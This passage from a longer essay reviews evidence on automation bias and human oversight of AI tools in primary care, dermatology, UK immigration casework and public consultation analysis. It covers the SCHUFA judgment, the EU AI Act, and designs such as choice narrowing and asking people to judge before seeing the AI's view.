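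The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool, and analysed data from 9,347 patients. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan.

Patients didn't clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were very uneven in size at some clinics. At one, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the tool. The trial suggests a large benefit is unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

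Better notes did not lead to better health, perhaps because so few treatments failed. About 60% of patients had a fever or an infection, and many of these illnesses clear up even after an imperfect diagnosis. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study in the same clinics, covered about 40,000 visits and found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with a nearly identical tool. Both results could be right if most of those errors had little effect within two weeks.

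The Kenyan officers showed little sign of trusting the tool too much. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 20% of it and ignored 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases, but they were judging from the records, and an officer who has examined a child may have good reasons she didn't write down.

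*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports that some doctors also disregarded AI summaries entirely because of small apparent errors.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured how far bad advice can mislead doctors. They gave 44 doctors with training in AI six written cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from ChatGPT that the doctors were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

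Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Training and free choice therefore didn't protect the doctors from the errors. But both groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have without AI.

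In a larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people notice mistakes. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The 623 participants, who had no medical training, each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They gave one answer with an AI's help and one without it. The AI was right about ten of the 12 photographs.

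Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help from the AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
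| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They made people more likely to follow the AI without helping them judge whether they should. The explanations rarely described skin features that weren't there. More often, they described an unclear feature as a definite sign of the wrong diagnosis.

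The researchers also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. The doctors' unaided accuracy was only 11.5%. AI help raised it by 21.5 points, and wrong predictions barely lowered it, but the doctors had very few right answers to lose. This weakens the claim in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's university, that expertise acted as a firewall. The trial with planted errors is a better test of whether AI can mislead doctors, because its participants did well when the advice was sound.

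Medical students given the same photographs seemed to defer to the AI more than the doctors did, which supports the idea that expertise helps. But the measure is doubtful, because the researchers counted people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still get both of two such cases wrong 78% of the time, so some of the students may have lacked knowledge rather than independence. Even the doctors appeared more deferential when they saw the AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis.

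### Better on average, worse when wrong

The trials that found benefits and those that found harm mostly made different comparisons. Trials such as Scout's compare people who have a tool with people who don't, and the tool is usually right. Qazi and colleagues compared good advice with advice that was wrong half the time. A tool can therefore do well in the first kind of trial and still mislead people when its advice is wrong.

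The skin study contains both results. With an AI that is right with probability *p*, the average change in accuracy from a prediction with a written explanation is

13.4 × *p* − 21.1 × (1 − *p*).

At the study's 83% accuracy, this gives a gain of about 7.7 points, as in the table. By the same method, written explanations beat bare predictions whenever the AI is right more than 58% of the time. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the written explanations, although they make people most likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

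Similarly, if only 5% of ChatGPT's recommendations had been wrong, a 28-point drop on those cases would have lowered doctors' average score by 1.4 points. An ordinary trial of 44 doctors would be unlikely to detect that, even though the drop would still be 28 points for the patients in that 5%.

Average accuracy can also hide differences between types of mistake. In the skin study, the AI mostly helped people recognise harmless moles, which reduced false alarms, but it hardly helped them find cancer. Accuracy rose by 11 points for moles, which implies a rise of only about one point for melanomas.

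Omissions are the hardest errors to see in these averages, because few of the studies looked for them directly.

| Study | What it measured about missing information |
|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | Omissions from the summary that doctors chose to mention |
| Stanford pilot | Omissions from the summary that doctors noticed and reported |
| Steinsbekk and colleagues | Gaps in the doctors' finished work, but not in the summaries |
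| Gao and colleagues | Completeness of the finished work |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Completeness of officers' notes, but not problems the tool failed to flag |
| Qazi and colleagues | Nothing, since the planted errors were in the advice |
| Xu and colleagues | Nothing, since people saw the whole photograph |
| UCLA | Nothing among its planned measures |

Scoring a doctor's care plan is a reasonable indirect test of the summary she used. If the summary omits something important and she doesn't find it elsewhere, the plan should lose marks. But a good score could mean either that the summary was complete or that she filled the gaps from memory or the original notes. When doctors get busier and stop opening the notes, scores are more likely to fall in the second case.

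Lin and colleagues built software to find omissions in AI summaries of medical records. It picks out the sentences in a record that doctors would normally include in a summary, then checks whether the AI summary covers them. For each of 25 hospital stays, two doctors reviewed the ten most important sentences that seemed to be missing. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions.

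The Stanford pilot also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that wrote those summaries, but doctors in the pilot reported omissions in only a quarter of summaries. Some of the difference may come from MedAgentBrief's extra drafting and checking steps, and from counting an omission when only one of two reviewers agreed. But the pilot's doctors also had to notice omissions themselves, while the reviewers had a list of possible omissions to check. The software can also miss omissions, because it learned what matters from doctors' past summaries and will tend to miss whatever those doctors habitually left out.

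## Government casework and the legal test of a human decision

Officials who decide on visas, benefits or deportations seldom find out when a misleading summary has led them to a wrong decision, whereas a doctor may see the patient get worse. The person affected may have to go to court to show that anything went wrong. If software prepared the case and an official signed it, the court may then have to work out who made the decision.

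### Software that picks the next case

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration decisions or enforcement. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Training materials mention recommendations about EU citizens' applications to stay after Brexit, the conditions of immigration bail, and deportations. The tool uses GPS tag data and records of people's detention, health and vulnerabilities. The Home Office refused to list the actions it recommends, arguing that migrants could use the list to game the system.

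Officials accept or reject each recommendation. They must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. Suppose an official thinks a recommendation has a probability *q* of being wrong, getting the case right is worth *V* minutes of her time, and writing an explanation takes *w* minutes. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are equally bad, she will reject only if

*q* × *V* > (1 − *q*) × *V* + *w*, or *q* > ½ + *w* ÷ (2*V*).

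If she doesn't have to write an explanation, she rejects the recommendation whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting it requires a five-minute explanation and *V* is 20, she needs to be 62.5% sure that it is wrong. A growing backlog makes her minutes scarcer, and if *V* falls to 10, she needs to be 75% sure. Requiring an equally long explanation for accepting would bring the threshold back to 50%. Having to explain only rejections also makes checking less worthwhile, because finding an error creates another task.

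It is reasonable to collect officials' reasons for rejecting recommendations, since managers can use them to see which rules to fix. But wrongly deporting someone is usually worse than delaying a case, so officials should reject a recommendation to deport even when their doubt about it is somewhat below 50%, and the form discourages them from doing so.

Officials can also change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance. Privacy International counts this as further pressure to accept. The longer period might occasionally encourage an unsure official to reject first and reconsider later. But once the shorter period has passed, officials can only change a rejection into an acceptance.

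The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, quotes the Home Office as saying that IPIC isn't an automated decision-making tool, that it involves no training or profiling, and that staff consider every recommendation. Business rules select records that meet certain conditions, managers can narrow the results, and the tool lists them in order of priority. The Home Office also says it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, while Privacy International writes of "punishing targets and casework backlogs". Both could be right, because an official with no target for accepting recommendations may still have one for finishing cases, and accepting a recommendation is quicker than rejecting it.

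The department's account shows that people used judgement when they wrote the rules, but an official can't reject a recommendation that never appears. If the rules can suggest relaxing bail conditions, someone they don't flag may wear a GPS tag for longer than necessary. Mistakes in the records matter too, as they did with the school in Minab. Privacy International says the Home Office has listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in thousands of cases. The group took its objections to the regulator in August 2025, in its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

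### Following advice selectively

Critics of IPIC mainly fear that officials will accept whatever it recommends. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this tendency, called automation bias, in experiments published in 2023. They gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert, and the researchers concluded there was no sign of automation bias.

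That is a narrow test, because someone who trusts algorithms and experts equally, and both too much, would pass it.

In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They didn't find it in a third experiment, with civil servants. They suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare-benefit cases, had made officials more alert. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from members of the public, and it is unclear whether officials will show it as memories of the scandal fade.

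If it does, a record of frequent rejections could be misleading. Suppose a tool wrongly recommends enforcement against ten people from each of two ethnic groups, and an official catches nine of the mistakes in one group and three in the other. One person in the first group and seven in the second still face wrongful enforcement, even though the tool treated both groups alike and the official's record of correcting 12 of 20 errors looks like attentive oversight.

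### Reading the public's views as themes

Consult, a tool from the UK government's Incubator for AI, prepares decisions about policies rather than individuals. Ministries regularly ask the public to comment on their plans, and some consultations draw more than 100,000 responses. Consult proposes a list of themes for each question based on all the responses. Policy staff edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

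Even before Consult existed, officials didn't read every consultation response themselves. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says that departments often pay outside consultants up to £100,000 to analyse one consultation, and that the work takes months. In a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the government announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

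The published evaluations compare Consult's choice of themes with reviewers' choices, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

*P* is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, and *R* is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. If a reviewer assigns two themes to a response and Consult finds only one of them, *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The table gives average scores from three sources: Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025), on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures; the water review; and Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), on a consultation about disability benefits.

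| Consultation | Consult and reviewers | Reviewers with each other | Responses reviewers left unchanged | Responses with no suitable theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (earlier consultation) | 60% | 14% |
| Water | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 | 73% | 4.5% |

Consult seems to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, but the benefits result is weaker than it looks. Reviewers saw Consult's themes first and changed any they disagreed with, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading would have given Consult a perfect score. Reviewers changed 27% of responses, so not all of them did this. The two scores also come from different rounds of review, and experts gave feedback on the themes between those rounds.

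For a batch of responses from an online campaign, Incubator for AI reports how Consult compared with reviewers and how the reviewers compared with each other in the same round. Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next round, with one reviewer per response, Consult's score rose to about 0.86. Better themes may explain some of the rise, but such a large change suggests that the score depends heavily on how the review works.

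The government's announcement also says that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Consult had two chances to match a group, while the groups had only one chance to match each other. If Consult matched each group 59% of the time, independently, it would match at least one of them 83% of the time.

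Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about the order of themes than about exact counts, and that Consult's rankings were nearly identical to the reviewers'. Most themes moved very little, but the top two changed places in the question they use as an illustration. Consult put theme A first, with 318 responses to theme B's 277, while reviewers put theme B first, with 329 to theme A's 250. A minister who wanted to know the public's main concern would have got a different answer from Consult than from the reviewers.

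A policymaker who reads only the themes can see roughly how common each reason is, but not how good an argument is or whether its author is a surgeon or someone who has never visited a clinic. If only one respondent has spotted a drafting mistake that would make the whole policy unworkable, she won't learn of it. The benefits evaluation excluded themes that covered fewer than 5% of responses from its ranking comparison. For a question with 5,000 responses, that could exclude a theme that 200 people raised.

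New themes are a particular weakness. In the Scottish consultation, reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. Some of the 793 were reviewers' mistakes or a way to record general disapproval. But reviewers later found that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list and were lost when it was shortened. They said they should have changed the AI's themes less. Staff also improved the list in places, for example by splitting a theme about all legally protected groups into one for each group.

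Policymakers can open the original responses from the dashboard, and the water team read important stakeholders' responses separately. English courts expect public bodies to consider consultation responses conscientiously. It is debatable whether a minister who has seen only a chart of themes has done so, though ministers relied on other people's summaries long before AI.

A department could ask respondents whether the themes represent their views. In a similar test, reported in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 people wrote down their opinion on a question and then rated an AI summary of other people's opinions. Ordinary language models were poor substitutes for these raters, as their scores never correlated above 0.4 with the human ratings. Departments have some time to test such checks, since the government plans to offer Consult across all departments in 2027,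 according to its sign-up page, *Consult* (2026).

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, protects people from decisions made entirely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having software prepare the decision and a person sign it. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited this workaround in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

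A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough description of its method, but claimed that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

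The court went through the three conditions in Article 22.

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word. The court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, so this condition was met.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The German court had found that lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and that a poor one led to refusal in almost all cases. That was enough.

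The score was therefore itself an automated decision. Under this reasoning, the credit agency makes the decision rather than the bank, so a bank employee who signs the refusal no longer counts as the human decision-maker.

The CJEU also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave people unprotected. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how the score works. Since the score counts as a decision, EU law prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, there must be safeguards, generally including the right to have a person intervene and to contest the result.

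The judgment settles that preparatory work can legally count as the decision, even if a human signs it off later. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner connected it to AI on the day it came out, noting that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions that someone else makes (reported in DataGuidance's *Hamburg*). The judgment also weakens part of the Home Office's defence of IPIC, at least in principle, because processing is automated whether software learned its rules from data or people wrote them. However, the judgment came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts.

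It is less clear how strongly someone must rely on a score. The court took the German court's description of lenders' behaviour as its starting point (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with poor scores. If loan officers with the same files but no scores would have refused 90, the scores changed about seven decisions. If they would have refused 40, the scores changed about 57. The court didn't ask for this comparison, but a bank would have to make it if it wanted to show that its staff really decide.

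The legal test is even harder to apply to summaries than to scores. A score points towards yes or no, so a court can count how often people follow it. A summary may recommend nothing and still determine the outcome by leaving something out. The immigration-law site EIN reports that the Home Office piloted two summarising tools in 2024, one to condense transcripts of asylum interviews and another to find and summarise policy information about countries. If a summary omits the applicant's account of an arrest, the caseworker may reject the claim for reasons that are entirely her own. She hasn't followed any recommendation, so it isn't clear what she has drawn on "strongly". Article 22 also protects individuals from decisions about them, so it would hardly apply to Consult's effect on a general policy.

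### What the AI Act requires of oversight

The EU's AI Act deals with automation bias more directly. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. The requirement therefore covers systems that help prepare a decision as well as those that decide automatically.

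But the article requires only that a system enable this awareness, as appropriate and proportionate, and doesn't limit how many errors overseers may miss. Awareness alone may not achieve much, given that doctors with AI training still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output. Article 14 is more specific about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

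The Act also has an exemption that is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment. As adopted in 2024, Article 6 lets a provider treat a system in a sensitive field as not high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, including by not materially influencing the decision. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. A tool that only converts documents into searchable text probably deserves the exemption. A tool that summarises asylum interviews is also preparatory, but researchers find it hard to measure whether such a tool materially influences decisions, and the provider is the first to assess this.

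None of these oversight duties applies to casework yet. The Act originally applied them to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley says took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some systems already on the market have longer to comply.

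### Whether oversight rules give false comfort

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they depend on people overseeing algorithms well, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. The rules then make faulty tools look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person if something goes wrong. The Home Office's statement that IPIC "provides recommendations only" could serve this purpose, whatever the department intends.

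Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that their form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before an agency adopted the algorithm.

Defenders of oversight rules reasonably reply that evidence that overseers often fail doesn't show that they always will, since experts, time and good information can all help. The tools would also remain if the rules were abolished, but a person who has lost a benefit could no longer use the legal duty of oversight to argue in court that nobody properly considered her case. The SCHUFA judgment shows that judges may look past a formal signature.

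This reply is a good argument against dropping human oversight, but Green's proposal doesn't require that. The disagreement is mostly about who has to prove what. If the rule only requires human oversight, the claimant may have to show that the official didn't really decide, often without access to the software. Green would make the agency show in advance that officials can catch the tool's mistakes. The Consult evaluations partly follow this approach, since the government published its results before a wide rollout. However, they measure whether reviewers agree with the software, not whether ministers make better policy with it.

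### The person in the file

Even an official with plenty of time and complete information may leave the person affected by a decision with no influence over it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that work on human oversight focuses too much on the professional who uses the AI, and asks whether the person affected still has room to "understand, question, and reshape" the decision.

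Ji argues that explaining how to reverse a refusal is not enough, because the explanation takes the applicant's goal for granted. For example, a rejected visa applicant might learn from software that she needs a higher income to qualify. That helps if she wants that visa, but doesn't show her whether another route would suit her better. If an official website ranks one route first and she applies for it, she seems to have chosen freely, although the ranking may have hidden the alternative. Ji calls this an "illusion of opting" and thinks it is most dangerous for people with little money, few trusted advisers and no room for mistakes.

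The argument is philosophical, and Ji doesn't measure how often this happens. It also fits some kinds of casework better than others. Someone choosing between visa routes may have an illusion of choice, but someone whom IPIC recommends for deportation does not. She may not know the tool exists, so she can't point out that it has her immigration status wrong, even though she may be the only person who could spot that mistake immediately.

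Ji proposes that institutions record the assumptions behind a recommendation, let people revisit decisions, and help them return to options that the system closed off. Keeping records and reviewing decisions are fairly ordinary administrative duties, but restoring a lost option is much harder. An agency would have to work out what the person would otherwise have done, and a deadline may have passed or a job may have gone to someone else.

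## Ways to keep the choice open, and when narrowing helps

Letting software remove options can improve people's decisions, even though a lost option is hard to restore. The strongest evidence comes from *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI removed some of the available actions and people chose from the rest. They made better decisions than people who chose freely, and slightly better ones than the AI made alone.

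### A shorter list that improved decisions

The experiment used a game in which a wildfire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player picks one burning tile and puts it out. The other fires may spread to healthy tiles next to them, and each burns out after three steps. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the last fire goes out. Each of the 1,600 participants played ten games.

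An AI trained on the game gave every burning tile a score between 0 and 1 for how useful it would be to put out next. The game then greyed out the weaker choices. A tile stayed available if

its score + *W* ≥ the best score − ε,

where *W* is a small random boost and ε sets how much freedom the player has. At ε = 1 the player can pick any burning tile, and at ε = 0 usually only the AI's favourite. Suppose five tiles score 1.00, 0.95, 0.92, 0.60 and 0.10. If ε is 0.1 and the boost is negligible, the player can choose among the first three.

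The researchers also designed a search for the best ε. It starts with the lower and upper halves of the range and has people play some games at the midpoint of each. It drops any half with clearly worse results, splits what remains in half and repeats. This works because the random boost makes average results change gradually with ε, so a bad result at one setting is evidence against nearby settings. On the recorded games, the search got closer to the best value than a method that spread the same number of games evenly.

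The best settings were around 0.1. Straitouri and colleagues report that at those settings, players lost 29.65% fewer tiles to fire than players with a free choice, and 2.31% fewer than the AI alone.

Most of that gain came from the AI, which was far better at the game than unaided people. The extra 2.31% may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best setting from the same games they used to measure it. Even so, adding people to the AI didn't make the results worse, whereas it did with Dell'Acqua's recruiters. The recruiters had to judge when to follow the AI and often judged badly, but the players never had to make that judgement because the game had already removed the choices that the AI rated worst.

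### When a shorter list helps

Suppose a person picks the best option from the full range with probability *a*. A shorter list still contains that option with probability *c*, and if it does, she picks it with probability *b*. The shorter list makes the best choice more likely if

*c* × *b* > *a*.

If the officer would find the best of 12 options half the time, and the best of three 80% of the time, a shortlist of three helps when it includes the best option on more than 62.5% of nights. For a more experienced colleague who finds the best of 12 on 76% of nights, and the best of three on the same 80%, the shortlist must include it on more than 95% of nights to help. The same shortlist can therefore improve a novice's choices while making an expert's worse.

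The harm the other choices would do also matters. As with the computer's flight routes, a rare but serious mistake can outweigh many small gains. If leaving the best option off the list does 20 times as much harm as the list prevents when it includes that option, the list must include it more than 95% of the time to do more good than harm. In the wildfire game, losing the best tile probably did little harm, since the player could usually pick one nearly as good and got another choice at the next step, whereas the officer can't take back a strike on the families.

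A game also makes it much easier to keep *c* high. The software could list every possible action because only burning tiles counted, but nobody can list every possible response to a column of vehicles, let alone every possible housing policy. The fire followed fixed rules, whereas an enemy can learn which responses the software tends to leave out. Every game ended with a score, so the researchers could compare settings across 16,000 games. An army can't replay one night thousands of times, and ministers may disagree, even afterwards, about what counts as a good result. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy task, and that anyone using such a system for high-stakes decisions would have to consider safety and fairness as well as average performance.

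The evidence is weaker for shortlists that people can ignore. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a language model's list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0).

Narrowing is therefore easiest to justify for frequent, reversible decisions with measurable results. The officer's decision has none of these features, so she needs ways to reopen the list.

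### Recovering what the summary left out

A system can link each sentence of a summary to its source. In Scout, the medical record tool that Gao and colleagues tested, every claim has a citation, and when the source is a note, the reader also sees the supporting passage. Their trial compared Scout with no AI tool, so it can't show how much the links contributed. If the officer's screen has 12 lines and each link takes 20 seconds to open and read, checking them all will take four of her eight minutes.

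Links help readers catch invented or distorted facts, but not omissions such as the families. Links can also reassure people who never open them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), 12 clinicians were observed working through difficult cases with AI tools. They tended to scan a language model's output for a single detail that confirmed their view, and then move on.

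Showing people a sample of what the system discarded deals with omissions more directly, though there seems to be no trial of it. A random sample is very unlikely to include the one decisive report. If the system discarded 3,000 reports and the officer reads 20 of them, she has a 0.7% chance of seeing the patrol's. But if 5% of the discarded reports mention civilians, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of those. Samples are therefore better for finding out what a system habitually drops than for correcting tonight's decision, and an analyst could read them during the day. Sampling just below the cut-off improves the odds of finding the decisive report. If the patrol's report ranked 60th and the system stopped at 50, ten reports drawn at random from the next 50 would include it 20% of the time.

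A second synthesis could also recover missing facts, if the officer saw only the points where the two differed. The second synthesis has to be independent, because a model given another opinion tends to repeat it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of eight models 61 difficult medical cases, with and without an expert's view, and told them to do their own analysis. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's in 66% of runs without the expert's view and 94% of runs with it.

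When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed, so newer models may be less affected. A correct expert view raised the average rate by 20 points, although some of that gain came from copying. Withholding the clinician's view from the second system therefore sacrifices some accuracy but preserves a real chance of disagreement.

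Lopez and colleagues also ran each model 20 times and kept a harmful suggestion from the clinician only if the model repeated it in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%. But a majority rule would also remove unusual good ideas. If a model proposed sending a scout in only four of 20 runs, the officer would never see that option.

### Who judges first

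To reduce anchoring, an organisation can ask people to record their own view before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions alongside the image. The other eight gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing the predictions and could then revise it.

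*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, and then saw the model's second opinion and a comparison of the two views.

| Measure | AI first or alongside | Person first |
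|---|---|---|
| Radiologists: reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Radiologists: accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Radiologists: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Doctors: overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Doctors: average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The two accuracy rows for radiologists cover only findings on which specialists seldom disagree. Giving their own judgment first lowered the radiologists' accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. At those rates, going first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The groups were small and the differences uncertain, but this is how a remedy for anchoring can lower average accuracy when the AI is good.

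The doctors' results fit this. Both groups did better than the 75% that doctors scored without AI, and the three-point gap between them could be due to chance. Doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI scored about 87% alone, so there was little bad advice to guard against. The trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is seriously wrong.

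Recording a view first seems to work partly by making people stick to it. The radiologists who did so changed only 5% of the answers the AI disagreed with, and they were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion in those cases. The doctors were more flexible, and after the AI's second opinion their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The person's answer may also bias the AI's. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had been given them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. Running the AI's analysis before giving it the doctor's answer, and hiding the result until she has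 finished her own analysis, would avoid the problem.

The extra time is modest. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order. Doctors who went first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding those who didn't follow the instructions.

In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainee GPs say they already choose to form their own view before consulting a language model. One says, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The trainee may be right, but the shoppers who read AI summaries of Amazon reviews were poor judges of what had influenced them.

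The officer would probably have to base her first view on the system's merged map of the situation, which still leaves out the families.

### Making people weigh the evidence

Recording a view first is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Others show the answer only on request, or make the person wait while it loads. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first. Fogliato and colleagues add that forcing techniques in general have improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but slowed decisions.

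Showing advice only on request may be the weakest of these measures. In the experiments with puzzles and film questions, people saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, and they usually did. A delay may also fail if people spend it waiting instead of thinking. These measures can also make people reject good advice, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Staff who dislike a safeguard will probably look for a way round it.

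Another approach is to change what the AI provides. Most systems recommend an answer and then explain it, but explanations don't reliably protect people from bad recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes dropping the recommendation. In this approach, called evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each option, and the person decides. The officer could see that a strike would stop armed vehicles before they reach the town, but that one patrol reported families among them. She could also ask for evidence on an option of her own, such as sending a scout.

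*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and suggests it for important decisions by experts who have time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best when an organisation has to make decisions at scale.

The experimental evidence so far is discouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that evaluative AI didn't improve decisions, and that participants paid only superficial attention to the evidence for and against. This is only one experiment, and experts with more at stake might read more carefully. But laying out the evidence clearly doesn't ensure that anyone weighs it. The officer would also depend on the system to find that evidence. If it never retrieved the patrol's report, the case against the strike would look weaker than it is.

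Presentation can still make some difference. Rahdari and colleagues found that clinicians engaged more critically when a visual layout let them compare the AI's reasoning at a glance, or when they wrote their request as a note to a specialist. These observations come from a few guided sessions, and the researchers didn't test whether the clinicians' decisions improved.

### Naming a move or flagging the moment

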